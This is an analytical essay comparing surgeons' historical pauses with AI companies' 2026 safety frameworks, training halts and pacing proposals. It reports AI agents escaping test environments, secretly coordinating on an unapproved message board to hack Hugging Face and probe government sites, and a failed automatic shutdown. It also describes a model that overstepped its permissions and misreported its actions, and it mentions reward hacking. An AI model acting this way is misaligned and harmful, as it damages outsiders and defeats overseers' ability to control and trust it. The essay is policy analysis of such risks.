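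The revision nevertheless weakened Anthropic's commitment to stop unilaterally. Any company is free to pause without a policy, and reporting a risk doesn't oblige anyone to stop. Stelling and colleagues praise Anthropic for explaining the change at length, but they also describe it as removing the unilateral pause commitments. The loss was smaller than some critics suggest, because the 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. But that version required a pause by default and treated a competitor's behaviour as a possible reason for an exception. Now Anthropic must establish that its competitors are either far behind or behaving responsibly before the commitment to pause applies.

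Anthropic's argument for the change is partly reasonable. A pause by one developer could leave frontier development to less careful ones, and nobody can be sure that it would make the world safer. However, the argument depends on Anthropic's forecast of what competitors would do, and Anthropic earns money by continuing. The argument is also weaker against a pause of a few weeks or months than against an indefinite one, and Anthropic could have kept a promise to make short pauses.

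Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a broader promise of his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it instead. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this last point, he writes, "we would stop". He names no finding that would change the company's mind, so outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping this promise.

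Amodei would prefer the law to bind everyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the deployment of a model if its risks were unacceptable. This would remove the competitive problem among the companies the law covered and take the decision away from the people with the most to gain. But it would not cover training, and it would cover internal use only if the law counted that as deployment.

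### The 2025 assessment

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. They assessed all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

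| Company | Overall score | Score on putting development on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 50% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 25% or less |

On this scale, 50% means a company has addressed a point moderately well but left important gaps, which differed between companies. OpenAI did not cover withdrawing models already in use. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but for released models it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". xAI, which makes the Grok models, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision almost entirely to its own judgement.

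Most companies did better at describing how they would decide whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, and several named the people responsible and the basis for the decision. But they lacked a standard that an outsider could check. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attempts to bypass them that could succeed. None defined the risk it would accept in terms of both the likelihood and the severity of a disaster. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Plans for keeping control of the AI itself scored especially low, with a median of 6%.

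Stelling and colleagues deliberately used the standards of much older industries, which makes the overall scores harsher than they look. A company that copied the best available practice on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework had led people to expect. Scores also depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. SaferAI ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

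The results are out of date, which is their main limitation on pausing. Anthropic earned its 50% for its 2025 policy, before it removed the unilateral commitment, and would probably score lower on this point today.

These promises now have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The EU also expects developers that sign its code of practice to supply a framework. Such rules make it riskier to break a written promise, but they may also encourage companies to write promises that are easy to keep.

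### Predicted capabilities and observed harm

Most triggers in these frameworks are capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or to automate AI research. Unlike the surgeons of the 1960s, a company is supposed to act before anyone is harmed.

AI companies had good reasons to choose capabilities as the trigger for pausing. Older industries such as aviation learned from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues list several ways this could fail for AI. The first serious accident might be irreversible or affect the whole world, leaving no chance to learn from it. Capabilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has built suitable safeguards. A model might hide a dangerous ability during tests or find a way around restrictions. Competition also gives companies a reason to hurry, so they may decide more cautiously in advance than under pressure.

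It is much easier to dispute whether a model has a capability than whether a patient has died. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It then changed the definition repeatedly. In version 3.0 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. That is believable, but each change also affected when the company would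 have to consider a delay.

xAI provides a more worrying example. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them. Whatever the reason, the thresholds disappeared just when they would have started to matter.

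Observed harm plays a smaller role in the frameworks. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised procedures for responding to incidents, which could include pausing training, but did not specify how serious an incident would have to be. The clearest case of a company stopping because of something that had already happened is OpenAI's 2026 pause. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI cited both the incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, so it was responding to both observed harm and a predicted capability.

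## The 2026 incident, the shelved model and the calls to slow down

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026, both times after models got out of restricted test environments. It also cancelled the release of a model that did badly in safety tests. In each case the company was reacting to something its own models had done, so these events are the closest AI has come to the surgeons' pauses. Before the first halt, many people in the industry already wanted slower progress, but mostly because of what they expected AI to do next.

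Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better AI models, which can then build even better ones. Anthropic published a report on the subject on 4 June. According to Scientific American, the company suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development. It loosely modelled this on arms-control agreements for nuclear missiles, and thought that the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". His doubt was understandable, because Anthropic had four months earlier dropped its promise to pause on its own, and the June proposal did not commit it to anything.

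### The staff statement of July

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

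They did not ask any company to stop. The reason given in the statement is the intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, however, OpenAI briefly stopped some of its training.

The signatories also disagreed about how to begin. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Like the biologists' appeal of 1974, the statement was precautionary. It didn't specify what findings should start or end a slowdown.

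### What OpenAI's agents did

The Hugging Face incident also took place in July. OpenAI was running AI agents in sandboxes, restricted computing environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes how about 700 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They used a shared message board that nobody had approved to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. Working together let them pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

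These details come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, the message board came back after a wipe, before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI discusses several possible causes. Some tasks were very difficult and gave the agents no safe way to give up. It also examines reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and how well its safeguards covered internal tests.

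The harm was small compared with what the agents had managed to do. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei, a competitor, called the economic damage minimal. The agents compromised accounts across four services, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *Fortune* reported in late September that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. By then OpenAI had disclosed several more incidents, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the attack on Hugging Face "the most severe event we've seen".

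The incident worried people mainly because the agents had attacked outsiders without being asked to. A surgeon's patient had at least agreed to the operation, while Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. METR's investigation gave the public an outside account of what happened, which no one had provided for the heart transplants of 1968. But three people had six days to investigate, and they studied how the agents behaved, not whether OpenAI was ready to resume training.

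### The first halt

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after the incident and moved resources to safety work. Accounts of the timing differ. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July, after the attack became public, while TechSpot describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August. These accounts may describe a single halt that OpenAI began in July and explained more fully in August.

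Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. Agents acquire many of their skills at this stage, so stopping it for two weeks was a substantive step. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, but it continued to release models. GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, came out in early September.

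### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei published an essay on 12 September that changed the debate about slowing down, because the head of a leading company was now arguing for it. In January he had called a slowdown fundamentally impossible, since autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that two developments changed his mind.

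Amodei cited two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He argued that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

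Amodei's argument therefore rests on a well-documented near miss and a forecast. The forecast assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly while alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend, will not improve much. He offers the six to 12 months as a personal worry and does not show how he arrived at it.

He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause, such as the open letter of 2023. He thought researchers could have done little with the extra time, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Starzl's team likewise used its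 pause in liver transplants for laboratory work on specific causes of death.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, a continuing role in checking its safety practices, reporting incidents and assessing how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
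3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone is complying.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The idea comes partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators would not themselves slow anything, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it had kept a promise to slow down.

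Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He expected progress to still seem fast. His proposal therefore differs from everything the surgeons did, and its success would be harder to recognise. Anyone can check whether a hospital has stopped operating by counting its operations, but a company that has slowed down still produces better models, and nobody knows how fast it would otherwise have gone.

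Puel thought this was the first time an AI company had promised to act without waiting for others, though he considered the measures modest. Whether it was the first is debatable, since OpenAI had already stopped some of its training. But that halt was temporary, while Anthropic was promising to give outsiders permanent access.

### The replies and the lawsuit

Altman and Elon Musk of xAI both backed the essay on the day it appeared. Three days later, in an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moved. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported being able to slow down, as the Google researcher Stephanie Chan noted in a comment on the July statement. That is weaker than promising to slow down. The agreement between rivals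 is notable, but none of these endorsements committed a company to a particular delay.

The agreement created a legal problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI business). The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs regarded the leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful deal among competitors. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

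The suit threatens Amodei's second step much more than a halt like OpenAI's, because a company that halts its own training makes no agreement with its rivals. Even if the suit fails, it can discourage coordination, because company lawyers now have a reason to keep executives from discussing limits with one another. A general antitrust exemption seems unlikely to win much expert support. In November, most of the antitrust specialists who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* opposed one, although they welcomed guidance from regulators.

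### What governments did

The US government had already shown that it could restrict a frontier model. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. It cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order limited who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop training or make the models safer.

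After the Hugging Face incident, the Senate opened an investigation of OpenAI. In September, President Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met and agreed to share information about AI dangers. Amodei later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could help one government warn the other about an escaped agent, but it does not oblige either to slow down. Trump ruled out slowing down unilaterally, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

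Governments also received information late. In June one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that held health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but the Australian authorities did not hear about the breach until September. Regulators cannot use an incident as a trigger if they learn of it three months later.

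### The second halt

On 20 September one of OpenAI's internal research models got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's account of the company's incident report, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

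OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training again. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, an agent took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agents do not appear to have exposed any confidential federal data. Transluce, an AI evaluator, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

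OpenAI's incident report connects the halt with the escape of 20 September. That explanation is more convincing than the government websites, which news reports tended to connect with the halt because the two announcements came so close together. The company had known for five days that a model could get out of its training environment and that its automatic shutdown might not work. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's improvements after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. The first restart had therefore come too early, at least for containment.

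This halt was broader than the first, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI therefore also gave up some of the internal work that a company can normally continue while it delays a release. It would not resume training the model that escaped. It planned to start a new run and do further work on alignment, which meant losing whatever it had spent on the old run.

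The company also said that before restarting it would validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. These conditions addressed the failure that had caused the halt, which Baylor St. Luke's did not do when it suspended heart transplants for two weeks in 2018. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but it named no pass mark for the tests and would judge the results itself.

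On 23 October, four weeks after the halt was announced, OpenAI said it had tightened security, barred internet access and resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Barring internet access is a clear change that an evaluator inside the company could check. OpenAI also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

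Three days into the second halt, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in carrying out tasks without human help.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately. These faults are worse together, because a person who relies on an agent's report will not find out that it has overstepped. They also matter more in a model that works alone for longer.

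The company frameworks described earlier mostly use capabilities as triggers, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, before any customer had used it. A surgeon who gives up a technique after poor results in animals does something similar. Tests like these can reveal a problem earlier than an incident would, but they depend on the model behaving in the test much as it would in use.

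OpenAI said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It is unclear what the bar was. Jain's explanation compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. If OpenAI's rule was that a new model must be no worse than the last, the standard depends on how good the last one was, and a series of equally flawed models would pass. A fixed limit, such as a cap on the share of tasks in which a model exceeds its permissions, would avoid this.

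OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for it but argues that a private business should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The case supports both points. OpenAI gave up a flagship release in a competitive market without being forced to, but no procedure that applied to the release would have let an outsider stop it.

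The cancellation covered one product. GPT-6 Astra remained available, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. Only the halt then in force restricted OpenAI's own use of its most capable models.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and the gap of about a month is consistent with that. It is unclear how much better GPT-6.2 did on the two evaluations its predecessor had failed, or whether OpenAI changed the model, the safeguards around it or both. Without comparable scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the model met the original standard or OpenAI changed the standard. OpenAI could settle this by publishing all three models' results on the same two evaluations, without revealing anything useful to attackers.

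### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he developed pacing into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. This closed a large gap in his June proposals, which had covered only deployment.

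The speed limit was the newest idea. Amodei distinguished ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He thought full self-improvement might soon be possible and that no company should do it. To keep the two uses separate, he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

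The waiting period would begin with every significantly better model, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and give evaluators time to find problems before that model influenced the next. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version, at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wanted the law to require.

Several critics calculated that this would only slightly delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimates below come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

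| Milestone | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | 37 days |

The delays are short because during each wait researchers would keep working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Later milestones slip further because more waits come before them. All the figures come from forecasting models built by the AI Futures Project, the research group Lifland writes for, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Lifland describes his estimates as medians of very wide ranges. Still, the longest delay in the table is less than half the "extra year or two" that Amodei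 had hoped to gain from pacing.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wanted the car to stop. He had understood Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second he thought 85 was closer.

Lifland was more welcoming. He supported the risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators, and thought the waiting period was promising if governments lengthened it. He disagreed more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but Lifland thought this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wanted the United States to pause AI research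 and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, he wanted the United States to resume as slowly as the race allowed.

Amodei's own figures support part of this criticism. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down, either by agreement or because the United States restricted its supply of advanced chips. Amodei favours such restrictions, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him that they leave room for reasonable precautions.

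Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also endorsed two limits that Amodei had placed on his proposed law. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. But he objected to Amodei's broader strategy of having Anthropic try to lead the field so that rivals will copy its safety practices. He argued that staying in front also encourages rivals to race, and he considered Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" as a model.

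Embedded evaluators had advanced further than any other part of Amodei's plan. Anthropic had started working with some by the end of November. OpenAI had made a much more limited arrangement, admitting METR's team for six days after an incident. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Advocacy does not compel a company to accept an evaluator, and an evaluator who finds a problem still has to persuade the company to act.

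### What stopped, and for how long

Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. He attributed the delay to a higher standard of alignment and security, and said no incident had caused it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

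| Company and dates | What stopped | Reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July or August | Reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Hugging Face incident | Sales of existing models and, in September, new releases |
| OpenAI, 25 September to 23 October | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Escape of 20 September | Sales of existing models |
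| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in two evaluations | Other GPT-6 models, then GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Higher standard of safety, with no incident | Research and sales of existing models |

OpenAI's two halts lasted about six weeks in total, not counting the run it held back for longer. Nobody else was required to stop, and neither company stopped selling its existing models.

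*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research would go on, though he suspected his estimate was slightly too low. Both can be right, because six weeks may shrink a company's lead noticeably while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The pause could still be worthwhile if the staff who have moved to safety work solve problems they would otherwise have reached too late.

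Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. Amodei said it would last "at least" six weeks, so the company can extend it. But he named a month for restarting without setting a test that the new security and alignment work would have to pass first.

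## Where the comparison between surgery and AI holds and where it fails

AI companies' pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. Surgeons' pauses lasted anywhere from two weeks to two decades, and one never ended.

| Case | Trigger | Who stopped | Who continued | Length | Work done meanwhile | Evidence for restarting | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitral valve surgery, 1920s | Eight of ten patients died within a week | Surgeons, once physicians sent no patients | Nobody | Nearly 20 years | Anaesthesia, transfusion and wartime heart surgery, none aimed at the valve | None in advance; patients who recovered in 1948 | Surgeons and referring physicians |
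| Liver replacement, 1964 | All seven patients died within 23 days | All three teams | Six teams added extra livers | 3½ years | Dog transplants, a new drug, tissue matching, organ storage | Dogs and kidney patients who lived | Starzl's team and his university's paediatricians |
| Heart transplants, from 1969 | About four in five patients died within a year | Most of 64 teams, separately | Stanford, Richmond, Cape Town, Paris | About ten years at many hospitals | Biopsy, patient selection and organ transport at Stanford | Stanford's results, then cyclosporine | Individual hospitals, then Medicare in 1987 |
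| Heart transplants in Britain, 1969 | Deaths, and a dispute over a donor | Surgeons; the government withheld money from 1973 | Nobody in Britain | Nearly ten years | Pig experiments, training, guidance on brain death | Stanford's results | A local health authority, after a national panel refused |
| Permanent Jarvik-7 hearts, 1985 | Strokes | Surgeons, though the FDA allowed more | Surgeons using it as a temporary bridge | Never resumed | Temporary use, newer devices | None for this device | Nobody |
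| Pig tissue trials, 1997 | A pig virus infected human cells in a laboratory | The FDA | Nobody in the United States | Some months | Tests for the virus | Working tests and follow-up plans | The FDA |
| Baylor St. Luke's heart programme, 2018 | Three deaths among nine patients | The hospital | Two neighbouring hospitals | 14 days | Internal review | The review and staffing changes | The hospital, but not Medicare |

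The liver pause may have been less complete than the table implies. *Orthotopic Liver Transplantation in Humans*, by Starzl, Brettschneider and colleagues, lists nine attempts to replace a human liver between March 1963 and May 1967, seven of them in Denver. Starzl's later accounts list only five in Denver, all from 1963. His team therefore seems to have tried the operation twice more during the period those accounts describe as a complete stop.

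In most of these cases, surgeons saw the deaths themselves, stopped without any agreement with other teams, and did not specify what result would end the pause. They resumed when somebody had a better method or drug, or at least a good explanation of the earlier deaths. Official approval, if it came at all, usually came years later. The main exception is the pig tissue trials, where a regulator stopped the work before anyone was known to have been harmed and set written conditions for resuming it.

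Surgeons' decision to resume an operation did not mean that it worked. Starzl, Porter and colleagues (1976) reported that only 27 of the first 93 liver transplant patients in Denver lived for a year.

### Counting the harm

A death after surgery is easy to count, and an autopsy can often explain it. Surgeons could also learn a lot from a few patients. If the first seven liver transplants had each offered an even chance of survival, the probability of all seven patients dying would have been (1/2)^7, or one in 128.

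The AI accidents that people fear most would be much rarer and much larger than those in surgery. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a disaster. The highest disaster rate *p* consistent with this record at 95% confidence comes from (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/n. To show that disasters happen less than once in a million tasks, a company would need about three million tasks without one. Even that might not be enough, because the tasks are not independent when copies of one model share the same faults and can act together, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face.

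Harm can also appear late, as chronic rejection did after heart transplants. With AI, poor detection or late disclosure can cause delays too, as happened with the Australian government website.

AI developers have an advantage over surgeons in that they can record everything an agent does and run the same task again, while a surgeon had one autopsy per patient. Developers can count escapes from test environments, though not catastrophes, and both of OpenAI's halts followed an escape. Escapes can reasonably replace deaths as a warning, provided the company detects and reports them.

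### Who takes the risk

Surgeons could defend a dangerous operation by saying that the patient was dying, had agreed to it and might benefit. That agreement was often flawed. According to History News Network, George Annas called the consent form that Barney Clark signed for his artificial heart "incomplete, internally inconsistent, and confusing". But Clark had at least agreed to something, unlike Hugging Face or the millions of people whom a worse incident could harm.

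The pig virus is therefore a closer parallel to AI than the failed heart transplants. When strangers share the risk, a developer needs a stronger justification for continuing, and its own willingness to proceed should count for less. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. Surgeons also judged their own results, but they could not operate without the cooperation of people who had less to gain.

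### Who could withhold what AI companies need

A transplant surgeon needed physicians to refer patients, families to donate organs, and a hospital to provide staff and beds. Any of them could end a programme by refusing, and no law was needed. An AI company also depends on others, but few of them could stop it as easily.

Computing power is the closest equivalent to the hospital. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that governments have leverage because frontier AI needs scarce chips and enormous data centres. This leverage works better on future growth than on current work, since a company can keep using chips it already owns. It may also weaken, because better training methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, as Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of a debate about pausing AI, explains. Governments would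 also have to want to use this leverage. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms that technology leaders accepted at the White House in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Investors could refuse to fund new models, but most of them bought shares expecting rapid progress. They may still tolerate a short delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but that shows little about how investors would react to a year's delay. Henry Souttar could not replace the physicians who declined to send him patients, whereas an AI company can carry on if a shareholder who objects to its risks sells to someone who doesn't.

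Customers have less direct control because they buy finished models. Cancelling a subscription reduces a company's income but does not interrupt training. The employees who signed the July statement may have more power, since companies need their skills. In Cambridge, anaesthetists and other staff prevented a heart transplant by refusing to assist, but the AI employees did not threaten to refuse work.

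Insurers influenced surgery mainly because they paid for it. An AI company's liability insurer pays only after something goes wrong. It could demand safeguards against familiar losses such as data breaches, where past claims help it set premiums. For a catastrophe it would have no past claims, and the damage might exceed everything the insurer and the company own. Mowshowitz regards legal liability as vital but thinks it "cannot do the job on its own" because the incentives are misaligned.

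### Rivals who carry on

Surgeons who stopped transplanting hearts had nothing to fear when Norman Shumway continued. The risk fell on his own patients, and anyone could copy what he learned. An AI company that continues puts everyone at risk, including the company that paused, and may gain a permanent lead. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. Alexander adds that the companies most concerned about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause.

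Money makes restraint harder. According to EconoTimes, scientific rivals may be able to hold back, but commercial ones rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. American AI companies also have Chinese competitors, which Amodei estimates are no more than six to 12 months behind in most cases. Some publish their models' weights, so an ability that American companies withheld might reach the public from China within a year.

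This argument is strong against a long pause by one company or country, but much weaker against a short one. By Amodei's estimate, a 90-day pause would use up between a quarter and a half of the American lead. The 2023 debaters called using a lead this way a "surgical pause", meaning a precise one. Developers would wait until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their rivals needed to catch up. But nobody knows exactly when that moment will come or how large the lead is, and developers who use up their lead on one pause can't use it for another.

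A joint pause would avoid the problem. Lord Hunt, a British Labour politician, reports that Demis Hassabis said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt cites as precedents Cold War nuclear agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. The precedents are imperfect, because chemical weapons never had anything like AI's potential for profit. Participants in the 2023 debate drew opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Gerald Monroe stressed that many countries had built them, while David Manheim stressed that fewer had done so than would have without treaties.

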